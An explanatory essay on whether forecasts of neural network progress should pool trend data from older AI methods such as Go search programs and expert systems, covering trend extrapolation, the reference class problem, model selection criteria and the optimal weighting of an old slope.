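# Should forecasts of neural network progress use data from other AI methods?

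## What is being extrapolated, and from which systems

Forecasters of artificial intelligence often measure how fast AI systems' results improved over some span of years, then assume that the rate will hold for a while. Almost all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple numerical units with connection strengths learned from data. For much of the field's history, though, the best results on many tasks came from other methods, such as expert systems, statistical models, and programs that used hand-written rules to search through possible moves. Anyone forecasting neural network progress has to decide whether to include those older results in the data.

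Suppose that at the start of 2015 a forecaster wanted to predict how strong neural programs for the board game Go would be in five years. There were decades of data on Go programs, but almost none of those programs used neural networks. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, a stone being a unit of handicap worth roughly one amateur grade. Zen, one of the strongest programs, gained close to a grade a year on a public server between 2009 and 2013. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) names three earlier neural attempts, from 1994, 1996 and 2008, and the 2008 network could not play at any reasonable level. The paper's own, much larger network was a few weeks old, and so was the one in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play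 Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014).

The forecaster has thirty years of data on non-neural programs and only a handful of points on neural ones. Extending the long record gives a gain of five stones by 2020, which is informative only if neural programs improve at the same pace as programs that got better for other reasons. A neural program passed the best human players in 2017, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The long record still had some value. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011, before neural networks mattered in Go, and predicted superhuman programs in four years. Brundage counts that as one year off. He adds that the trend then slowed, so a forecaster who refitted it in 2015 would probably have predicted a later date.

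### Drawing the line

This example uses trend extrapolation, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes as the most widely used statistical forecasting method. The forecaster chooses a measure, a set of systems and a scale, then fits a line and extends it. Most of the judgement goes into the three choices made before fitting.

The same history of progress can speed up on one measure and slow down on another. Grace gives the example of machine translation, where gains in percentage accuracy had been shrinking. A point gained at 90% accuracy arguably adds more to the software's usefulness than a point gained at 30%, so progress in usefulness may not be slowing even when gains in accuracy are.

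A paradigm is a family of methods that improve by the same means, so one account explains the progress of all of them. A restricted fit uses only systems from the paradigm being forecast, while a pooled fit draws a single line through systems from several paradigms. For Go in 2015, a pooled fit can use decades of results, but a restricted fit has almost no data.

Then the scale. The line itself is

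*y* = *a* + *bt*

where *t* is the date, *a* the level at *t* = 0 and *b* the slope. A quantity *x* that grows by a steady percentage each year curves upwards on an ordinary plot, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, so forecasters usually set *y* = ln *x*. The slope then converts into a doubling time *T*. When *x* doubles, ln *x* rises by ln 2, and the line takes *T* years to rise that far, so

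*bT* = ln 2, and therefore *T* = ln 2 / *b* ≈ 0.693 / *b*.

A slope of 0.35 a year, for instance, means a doubling about every two years.

Some measures are already logarithmic, so taking another logarithm would be a mistake. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are the main example. As *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) explains, the ratio of two players' expected scores is 10 raised to the power of their rating difference over 400, so steady gains in Elo mean exponential growth in that ratio. Grace reports that chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, which means the leading program's odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every 2.4 years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, likewise fits a straight line without taking a logarithm of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model.

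Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give a modern example of the whole procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They measure the time horizons of leading language models released between 2019 and 2025. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers fit a line to the logarithms of the horizons by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

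OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, some 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, those doublings take 3.7 years and end around the start of 2029; the ends of the confidence interval give 3.0 and 4.3 years. Kwa and colleagues put the month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. o3 sits above their fitted line, so starting from the line gives a later date than starting from o3. The date depends almost entirely on the doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update from METR, the evaluation organisation behind the study, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would shorten the 3.7 years to 1.6. The data do not include chess programs or expert systems, and could not, since such programs cannot attempt the tasks.

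Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the cost records of 53 technologies to study how far an extrapolated trend line misses. They prefer a random walk with drift, *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ, to the textbook model, *y*ₜ = *y*₀ + *μt* + *e*ₜ. In both, *μ* is the slope, but the shocks *n*ₜ are permanent, while the noise *e*ₜ affects only a single year. If the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation *K*, their sum after *τ* years has standard deviation *K*√*τ*, and a misjudged slope adds an error that grows in proportion to *τ*. Farmer and Lafond tested this out of sample by fitting the model to early data and scoring its predictions of later data. Their records do contain structural breaks, dates at which a trend changes, but these are not frequent or severe enough to make forecasting hopeless.

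Farmer and Lafond also combined the forecast errors of all the technologies to estimate how wrong such forecasts tend to be, because the individual series were short, often 15 or 20 points. Each technology kept its own slope. A forecaster of neural networks could in principle do the same, using the longer history of AI to set the width of the error bars but only neural network data to estimate the rate of progress. However, Farmer and Lafond tested only unit costs, and capability scores may not behave the same way. The fitted trend also doesn't have to be a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several candidate curves and compares how well each predicts data outside the fit.

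### Neural networks and the older methods

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a simple function of the sum. During training, the network processes examples and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, so programmers don't have to write in the knowledge by hand. Neural networks have improved mainly through more data and more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, together with designs that make good use of both. Maddison and colleagues tested a single design at different sizes. A network with 3 layers and 16 pattern detectors per layer won 3.4% of its games against GnuGo, a traditional Go program, while one with 12 layers and 128 detectors per layer won 97.2%.

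Search programs try moves, replies and replies to the replies, then score the resulting positions with an evaluation rule that a programmer has written. Better rules and faster machines both improve play. Grace cites an estimate that a chess program needs a sixfold increase in speed to look one level deeper, and experiments from the 1970s in which each extra level added about 200 Elo points, with smaller gains above a rating of 2,000. In Go, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power did little between about 2000 and 2006. Faster processors began to help again after programmers switched to a new non-neural paradigm, a form of Monte Carlo search that judges a position by playing many random games from it.

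Expert systems are collections of if-then rules that programmers write from what human specialists tell them. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Such a system improves when somebody adds or corrects rules, so skilled labour is the limiting input. Running it on a processor twice as fast produces the same conclusions sooner.

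Statistical models are more like neural networks. Support vector machines, which sort cases by finding the widest margin between two classes, and phrase-based translation, which counts how phrases correspond in translated texts, both learn from data, though people design many of the features they use. More data helps them too. Grace reports two studies of speech recognition, from 2000 and 2002, in which word error rates fell linearly as training data grew exponentially. "Non-neural" is therefore a loose category, and some of the methods in it improved in ways that neural networks also do.

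Neural networks and other AI methods developed side by side for decades. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple perceptrons could compute, and interest declined. Expert systems boomed commercially in the 1980s, when backpropagation, a practical method for training networks with several layers, also came into wide use. Statistical models then dominated language and vision for most of the 1990s and 2000s. In 2012 a deep network later known as AlexNet beat traditional computer vision systems by a very large margin on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in most current language models, in 2017. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI counts as the first reasoning models, meaning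 language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### What the forecast is about

Gruetzemacher and colleagues separate indicators, the variables with data to extrapolate, from targets, the things being forecast. Forecasters in this area have at least three targets: the future of neural networks, the best performance on a task by any method, and the date when some capability arrives. They often conflate these targets.

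Farmer and Lafond give an example from outside AI that shows why the choice of systems matters. Coal, nuclear power and solar panels all produce electricity. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, coal has no long-run price trend, and nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled in cost. A single trend line fitted to all three would forecast each of them poorly. But a buyer who only wants the cheapest electricity in 2030 needs the history of every source that might be cheapest by then.

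The AI counterpart of the cheapest source is the envelope trend, the curve traced by the best system at each date, whatever its method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that search programs gain one stone a year and neural programs start three stones behind but gain two. If *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the level and slope of the search programs, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ those of the neural ones, the lines cross at

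*t* = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / (*b*₂ − *b*₁) = 3 / (2 − 1) = 3 years.

For those three years the envelope consists entirely of search programs, so it contains no information about how fast neural programs improve. A forecast of neural programs based on it would get the rate wrong by half. But a forecast of the best Go program in year two should use that envelope, and a forecast for year five needs both the search and neural lines.

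Forecasting when AI will reach a capability requires a threshold as well as a trend line, and the threshold usually doesn't depend on which AI method reaches it. The standard example of a successful forecast is the chess projection in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and correctly projected that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Two conditions helped. Kasparov had a rating on the same scale as the machines, and Deep Blue, which beat him, was a fast search program much like those in the data. This kind of extrapolation is weaker when either condition is missing.

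For broader capabilities, people do not agree on the threshold. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that one expert survey from 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those are opinions rather than fitted trends, but the 69-year gap between them depends on the definition, and no choice of historical data will close it. Older AI can still inform forecasts of an arrival date as a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a rate or a frequency, such as how long machines took to get from beginner to champion. Grace estimates that this took more than thirty years in Go.

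### Inputs and performance

Across all three targets, some trends track inputs to AI systems, such as training compute, data and model size, while others track performance, such as Elo ratings, error rates and time horizons. The two kinds of trend can behave differently at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* covers 139 systems from 1952 to 2021, mostly neural networks but with some support vector machines and other statistical models. It finds no break in the growth of model size in 2011–2012, just when neural networks began to win at image recognition. (Training compute is a different series, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that it grew 300,000-fold between those two systems.) Epoch AI interprets the lack of a break as a sign that learned models had kept improving along their old trend until they overtook competing methods, which is another case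 of two trend lines crossing. It claims only weak support for this interpretation and calls its sample biased and noisy.

Forecasting performance from an input trend requires a second relation, of the form *performance* = *c* + *k* log(*compute*). If compute doubles *g* times a year and *k* is the gain per doubling, performance rises by *kg* a year. Hardware trends can be common to every paradigm, so *g* is easier to carry over from older AI than *k*. Grace's figures for Monte Carlo Go programs suggest a gain of roughly 100 Elo points per doubling of computation during play, and less at higher strengths. Go programs from 2000 to 2006 gained almost nothing per doubling, although processor power kept doubling about every two years.

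## How to decide which systems belong in one trend

Choosing between a pooled fit and a restricted one is a case of the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes with different records, so the estimate depends on which class is used. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, quotes an old example about Jones, a Texan philosopher. In the example, 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Franklin says nobody knows how to combine the two figures to estimate the chance that Jones is a millionaire.

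Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin agrees, except that he would not narrow the class by irrelevant attributes. He discusses Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same New York airport in the same period. Shonubi also had a day job collecting bridge tolls, but there was no reason to think this affected how much he carried. Franklin considers a feature relevant if it correlates with the outcome, and his ideal class contains the cases that share every relevant feature. If that class is too small, the forecaster has to use wider classes, which may conflict, as they do for Jones.

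Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that treating a forecast as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Philosophers usually blame the problem on the frequency account of probability, but he found versions of it in the classical, logical, propensity and subjective accounts as well. He argued that the accounts that do escape it offer too little guidance on what to believe. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) follows Hájek and argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief. Someone who gives a 40% chance of some capability by 2030 should therefore still explain which past systems influenced that estimate.

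### From all AI to reasoning models

For a forecast about today's leading language models, the candidate classes mostly sit inside one another.

| Class | Record begins | Systems lost by narrowing to this class |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1950s | None |
| Learning systems | 1950s | Chess search programs, expert systems |
| Neural networks | Late 1950s | Support vector machines, phrase-based translation |
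| Deep networks | About 2012, in wide use | Perceptrons, small networks of the 1980s and 1990s |
| Transformers | 2017 | AlexNet, AlphaGo |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | GPT-4 and other models that answer directly |

As of October 2026, the widest class covers some seventy years and the narrowest about two. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the system in question but leaves fewer of them. Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that a class whose members must match the case in every way is empty. The standard error of a simple average is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so a class a quarter of the size gives an estimate twice as uncertain. The uncertainty of a trend grows even more, because a narrow class usually covers fewer years too.

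Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, compares choosing a reference class to fitting a curve. Too narrow a class follows the noise in the data, like a curve with too many bends, while too broad a class misses real differences, like a straight line drawn through points that curve. Excluding systems therefore helps only if they improved at a different rate from the rest. If transformers improve at the same pace as other deep networks, restricting the class to transformers discards useful data, as would estimating how much heroin Shonubi smuggled only from smugglers who, like him, collected tolls.

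The classes are nested only if the forecaster sorts systems by technique. Sorting by task gives classes that partly overlap those in the table. Someone forecasting Go programs in 2015 had much the same problem as someone estimating Jones's wealth. A future neural Go program would belong to both the class of Go programs and the class of deep networks, but few systems other than the two networks of late 2014 were in both. Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle which of the two classes to use, because neither contains the other.

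### Three tests for membership

To decide whether two systems belong in one trend, forecasters can ask whether the systems use the same technique, improve for the same reason, or produce results that follow the same statistical pattern.

Technique is the easiest to check, because anyone can find out whether a system is built from layers of units with learned weights without looking at its results. But a technique has no natural level of description. A transformer is also a deep network, a neural network and a learning system, so "same technique" could describe four of the six rows in the table. Systems that share a technique may also progress at different rates, and the rate is what the forecaster wants to know.

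The cause of improvement bears more directly on the rate, and it defines a paradigm. We can test for it by changing one input, holding the others fixed, and measuring how much the results change, as Maddison and colleagues did when they varied the number of layers in Go networks. Two systems belong in one trend if they respond to the same inputs in roughly the same way. MYCIN doesn't belong with any neural network, because a faster processor would have left its conclusions unchanged. The statistical speech recognisers of around 2000 have a stronger case, because more training data improved them, as it does neural networks.

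This test is the most informative of the three but the hardest to carry out, because few people rerun thirty-year-old programs with one input changed, and progress usually has several causes. Forecasters also disagree about causes. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives the example of a critic who rejects a forecast based on computing trends because they doubt that computing power is the main driver of AI progress. A longer record of computing power would not resolve that disagreement.

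Statistical behaviour is something a forecaster can test with numbers alone. Cheng's proposal for courts is to treat rival reference classes as rival models and compare them using a standard criterion, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2*p* − 2 ln *L*

Here *p* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the likelihood of the best-fitting version of the model, meaning how probable that version makes the data. Lower scores are better, and each extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so it helps only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh that penalty. For lines with normally distributed errors, the formula reduces to *n* ln(*RSS*/*n*) + 2*p* plus a constant, where *RSS* is the sum of squared gaps between the *n* points and the lines.

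AIC can compare only models of the same data, so the forecaster can't score a pooled fit on thirty systems against a restricted fit on twelve. The way around this is to model all thirty systems twice, once with a single line and once with separate lines for neural and non-neural systems. The separate neural line is exactly the restricted fit. With invented numbers, say that the single line has two parameters and an *RSS* of 12, and the separate lines have four parameters and an *RSS* of 10. The scores are

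30 ln(12/30) + 4 = −23.5 for one line, and 30 ln(10/30) + 8 = −25.0 for two.

The separate lines win narrowly, which is a modest reason to leave the older systems out when estimating the neural rate.

Cheng claims only that such criteria rank the classes somebody has proposed. No one knows how to find the single best class. Ranking is enough for a court with two parties, and it would be enough for a forecaster choosing between two fits. But matching slopes can be a coincidence. If a search program gains 50 Elo points a year from faster chips and a neural program gains 50 from more training, one line will fit both until either source of gains runs short. Also, with only three or four neural systems, most tests will fail to detect a difference in slope, and that failure isn't evidence that the slopes are equal.

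### AlphaGo and the early networks

None of the three tests supports grouping MYCIN with neural networks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that beat a leading professional in 2016, is harder to place. One of its neural networks proposed promising moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A Monte Carlo tree search, a method that non-neural Go programs already used, decided which sequences of moves to explore. The search scored each new position by averaging the second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, in which a small non-neural model chose the moves using human-designed features.

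AlphaGo therefore shares a technique with both classes. It also had two ways to improve, through better networks or through more search. A forecaster can keep these apart, at least roughly, by writing the program's rating as

*R* = *a* + *s* log₂(*search*) + *q*

where *s* is the gain from each doubling of search and *q* is the contribution of the networks. The record of older Monte Carlo programs is then useful for estimating *s*, which Grace's figures put at something like 100 Elo points, and close to useless for *q*. The 2014 network of Maddison and colleagues, which beat GnuGo without searching at all, is informative about *q* and not about *s*. The formula assumes that search adds as much to a program with good networks as to one without, which is probably false, because the networks change which moves the program searches. A forecaster who needs a single line can at least fit it with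 and without AlphaGo and see how far the slope moves.

The small networks of the 1980s and 1990s are hard to place for a different reason. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with about 10,000 adjustable weights to read handwritten postcode digits, using some 7,000 images. In 2012 AlexNet used the same basic design and training method with 60 million weights and 1.2 million images. The two belong in one trend if systems are grouped by technique. It's less clear that they do if systems are grouped by what caused their progress, since later networks improved largely because people could make them thousands of times larger, and nobody in 1989 had the machines or the data for that.

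Whether early neural networks fit the same trend as later ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI found no break in the growth of model size in 2011–2012, so the early networks may well belong in a trend of model size. Playing strength at Go is different because the 2008 network could not play at any reasonable level, and a program that loses every game gets the same score after it improves a little. A series of such programs would show a slope near zero however fast the networks were improving. One remedy is to plot performance against network size or training data instead of date. The 1989 network might then fall at the low end of the same curve as AlexNet, even if it makes no sense to put the two on one timeline.

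### Choosing the class after the fact

Six classes, three measures and five starting dates give ninety possible trend lines. Someone who wants a particular forecast can probably find a line that leads to it, then think of a reason for choosing it. Cheng worries about lawyers doing the same. A plaintiff who blames her cancer on a chemical spill might compare herself with women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the defendant might compare her with smokers. Both classes are reasonable, so a jury can't choose between them by ruling out silly ones.

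AI forecasters have also argued about how to choose similar cases. *Inside Outside View* describes an experiment in which students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while other students expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. The economist Robin Hanson concluded from such results that people thinking about the distant future should also start from a class of similar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class it prefers. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that choosing a class already requires some idea of which cases are similar.

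The phrase "outside view" can hide the choice of which systems belong in one trend. Kokotajlo found that people used it to mean reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to surveys, and a general feeling that a claim sounds too weird. He guessed that about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He wants people to drop the phrase and name the method, and to keep "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and "analogy" for anything looser. He lists trend extrapolation as an outside view, but as an inside view when it comes with an argument for that particular trend. By that standard, an argument for either a pooled or a restricted fit is partly an inside view, since it rests on a claim about what drives progress. One reviewer of the post agreed that people should be more specific but thought a permanent ban on the phrase went too far.

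*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) explains why a formula like AIC can't catch this kind of cheating. If someone takes the cubic curve that best fits some data and declares it a model of its own, with nothing left to adjust, then *p* is zero and the fit is excellent. AIC ranks this model above every competitor whose fitted parameters are counted. The formula doesn't include the four numbers that somebody tuned beforehand. Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that such criteria are reliable only if there is a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each candidate. The same curve would be a respectable candidate if a theory had suggested it in advance.

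Choosing the groups by how well they fit the data can mislead a forecaster. Suppose several of the thirty invented systems were hybrids that could be classed as either neural or non-neural, and the forecaster tried a few groupings and kept the one with the best fit. If that choice counts as one more parameter, the score for separate lines rises from −25.0 to −23.0, and the single line has the better (lower) score, at −23.5.

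Forecasters can choose which systems to include before they see the results. This works well for future data but poorly for past data, because anyone choosing in 2026 already knows how neural networks have done since 2012. Forecasters can still give reasons for their choice that don't depend on the trend's slope. For example, they could start the trend in 2017 because the transformer was published that year, rather than because they scanned the series and found a bend there.

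Forecasters can also report results for several reference classes to show how much the forecast changes between them. Kokotajlo cites Tom Davidson, whose forecast of transformative AI used four reference classes, as someone who could produce actual data when asked. If a pooled fit gives 2029 and a restricted fit gives 2030, the choice hardly matters, but if the restricted fit gives 2045, readers can see that the forecast depends on it. Forecasters still have to decide which classes to report, though, so their selection can still affect the result.

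Weighting the classes combines their different answers into one. Franklin argues that when estimates conflict, any combination of them is unreliable. Kokotajlo objects to the common practice of setting the weights by intuition, which he thinks people wrongly attribute to research on forecasting tournaments. An average can also be misleading. For example, equal weights on 2029 and 2045 give 2037, which neither fit supports, so it is better to keep both dates and give each a probability.

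Past accuracy is a better basis for weights, and it is easier to assess across many forecasts. Roth and Tolbert show that if two models disagree substantially over a large share of cases, the outcomes will be evidence against at least one of them, and the forecaster can use the errors to correct it. Someone with pooled and restricted forecasts for fifty benchmarks could check which came closer on the benchmarks where the two differ. Roth and Tolbert's method doesn't help with a single prediction, such as the year when AI first automates an entire profession.

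### Tasks with no trend to extend

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that past capabilities of any kind are a poor guide to tasks that AI can't yet do. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks, he would base forecasts on how hard the task is, using the computing power of the human brain, the available training data, and the resources needed to tell a system whether it has succeeded.

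Two of Erdil's examples bear on the choice of data. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write down rules for it. That was a fair summary of much of older AI, but deep learning soon proved it wrong. Later economists drew on deep learning itself. The leading systems between 2012 and 2019 were mostly networks trained to predict labels, so these economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. Although they had restricted their evidence to neural networks, they failed to anticipate the later systems that write text and produce images. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation.

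Erdil's alternative produces numbers only under strong assumptions. He estimates that developers could already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, the amount of training data a human gets in a lifetime, so they lacked only a good enough learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one would take more than the 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations already used for AI, but no more than 10⁴⁵, an upper bound on what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which implies a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, halves it to account for model uncertainty, and then argues that the true figure is significantly above 10%.

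The even spread over powers of ten is a guess, and the human brain is a single case, so in Kokotajlo's terms this is an analogy, not a reference class. Erdil also selects failures of extrapolation but doesn't score forecasts based on task difficulty over the same years. His strongest example of such a forecast is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, a date that hasn't arrived yet.

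Even Erdil's division of tasks into those AI can do and those it can't depends on which systems the forecaster counts. In 2012, only non-neural programs could play Go at a reasonable level. A forecaster looking only at neural networks would have put Go among the tasks AI couldn't do and based the forecast on the game's difficulty. Yamashita instead extended the trend from the older programs, and the resulting forecast was off by a year.

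## The argument for using neural network data only

Yamashita's forecast used no neural network data and still came close, so older systems can clearly be useful. A forecaster who leaves them out, for instance by starting every trend in 2012, can defend the choice as follows:

1. A past rate of progress is a guide to the future only while the process behind it continues.
2. Non-neural systems improved by a different process from neural networks.
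3. So their rate of improvement is no guide to neural networks.

A rate does depend on the process behind it, but the older methods had more in common with neural networks than this argument implies. Even if they had nothing in common, the conclusion would be too strong, because a slope estimated from a different process can still make a forecast more accurate when there are only a few data points for neural networks.

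### When a past rate stops being a guide

Forecasts based on Robin Hanson's informal survey of AI researchers depend entirely on the past rate of progress continuing. From 2012 onwards, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), he asked researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level ability. Most said less than 10%. At the same rate, a subfield that covered 10% of the distance in twenty years would need another 180 years, and one that covered 5% would need another 380.

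AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) puts the figure for all Hanson's respondents at 372 years. A larger survey from 2016 used the same method and gave 36 years. In that survey, answers from people who had worked in their subfield for at least twenty years implied 142 years, while answers about deep learning or machine learning as a whole implied 32.

Hanson's earliest respondents were looking back on the twenty years to 2012, which included very little deep learning. If that is why their answers implied such long timelines, the survey is a good example of how the rate of progress in an old process can be a poor guide to a new one. But the two surveys asked different people in different years, and the answers are impressions rather than measurements. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents also said that progress was speeding up, which undermines the method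 regardless of which subfield they had in mind.

The same condition applies to neural networks. Someone who discards data from chess programs because the process changed around 2012 has to explain why it didn't change again in 2017 with the transformer, or in 2024 with reasoning models. A short record can also understate uncertainty. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) warns of this for short windows taken from stable periods, and mentions the Great Moderation, a long calm period in economic data before the 2008 crisis. Some trends have also continued through several changes of technology, which is the main reason for using a longer history.

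### What the older methods shared with neural networks

Suppose that a family of methods improves at a rate

*b* = *kg* + *r*

where *g* is the number of times computing power doubles each year, *k* is the gain from each doubling, and *r* covers everything else, such as better ideas and more data. Two families that run on the same chips have the same *g*. With subscript 1 for the older methods and 2 for neural networks, the difference between their slopes is

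*d* = (*k*₁ − *k*₂)*g* + (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Shared hardware therefore makes the slopes similar only if both families respond to it in the same way. In computer Go, two families of programs responded very differently, although neither was neural. Hardware improvements alone added about 50 Elo points a year to the Monte Carlo programs and close to zero to the programs of 2000 to 2006 that they replaced.

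Neural networks benefit greatly from more computing power, in part because large networks often work well even with more weights (adjustable parameters) than data points. Classical statistics warned against such models because they tend to memorize noise. AlexNet, for example, had about 50 weights for every training image. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of examples times the number of weights, so doubling both takes about four times as much computation. Expert systems have no comparable way of using more computation to produce better answers.

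Some researchers also worked on both neural networks and other methods. Aja Huang, one of the researchers behind the 2014 Go network, had earlier written Erica, a Monte Carlo program that won the Go event at the 2010 Computer Olympiad. Vision researchers tested both traditional systems and neural networks on ImageNet. Shared tests probably make slopes more alike, since the last few errors on a test tend to be hard for any method.

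Shared funding can also link the rates of progress in two AI methods so that one falls as the other rises. If money and researchers leave expert systems for neural networks, progress on expert systems slows while progress on neural networks speeds up.

Robin Hanson doubts that neural networks have much changed how AI progresses. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that the AI boom of the time looked no different from the outside than earlier booms, and that most innovation consists of many small improvements with an occasional bigger one. He pointed out that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field when measured by citations. If he is right, neural networks are another batch of small improvements, and it would be odd to discard the earlier data. But citations measure how much attention researchers pay to one another's papers, and they could stay evenly spread even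 if one family of methods improved ten times as fast as another.

So the claim that older systems improved by a different process is about half right. They drew on many of the same inputs as neural networks but often responded to them differently, which directly affects the slope. We can't infer the size of *d* from any of this.

### How much weight an old slope should get

Calling the old rate "no guide" amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A little algebra shows when that is nearly correct.

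Let *β* be the true neural slope. A line through the neural systems gives an estimate *B*₂ = *β* + *e*₂, where the error *e*₂ averages zero and has variance *v*₂. A line through the older systems gives *B*₁ = *β* + *d* + *e*₁, where *e*₁ averages zero and has variance *v*₁. Assume that the two errors are independent. The forecaster blends the estimates, with weight *w* on the old one:

*wB*₁ + (1 − *w*)*B*₂ = *β* + *wd* + *we*₁ + (1 − *w*)*e*₂

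Everything after *β* is error. The cross terms vanish when we square it and take the average, because the errors are independent and average zero. That leaves an expected squared error of

*w*²(*d*² + *v*₁) + (1 − *w*)²*v*₂

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero:

2*w*(*d*² + *v*₁) − 2(1 − *w*)*v*₂ = 0, and therefore *w* = *v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *d*²).

With this weight, the expected squared error is (1 − *w*)*v*₂. The neural slope alone has an expected squared error of *v*₂, so adding the old slope removes a share *w* of that error. The weight is zero only if the forecaster knows the neural slope exactly. Otherwise, the old slope always reduces the expected squared error a little, provided that the forecaster knows *d*.

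We also need the variance of a fitted slope. For one result a year with independent noise of standard deviation *s*, it is *s*² divided by the sum of squared distances between each date and the average date. For *n* consecutive years that sum is *n*(*n*² − 1)/12, so

slope variance = 12*s*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The variance falls roughly with the cube of *n*, which is why a few extra years make such a difference.

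With *s* = 0.5 on a log₁₀ scale, results typically miss the line by a factor of about three. Twenty old points then give *v*₁ = 0.0004, five new ones give *v*₂ = 0.025, and ten new ones give *v*₂ = 0.003. The two paradigms' yearly growth factors differ by a factor of 1.26 if *d* = 0.1 and 3.2 if *d* = 0.5. The typical errors below are root-mean-square errors in the slope.

| New points | *d* per year | Weight on old slope | Typical error, new slope only | Typical error, best blend |
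|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.158 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.158 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The old data are very useful when there are five new points and the difference is small. A slope error of 0.158 a year grows to 0.79 over five years, a factor of about six, and the blend cuts that to a factor of 2.7. With ten new points and a large difference, the old data are of no practical use.

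The old slope also loses weight as neural data accumulate. A task with one neural result a year from 2012 to 2026 has fifteen new points, and the old slope then gets a weight of only 0.08, even if *d* is 0.1. Several results a year would reduce the weight further if their noise were independent, but systems released in the same year tend to use the same ideas.

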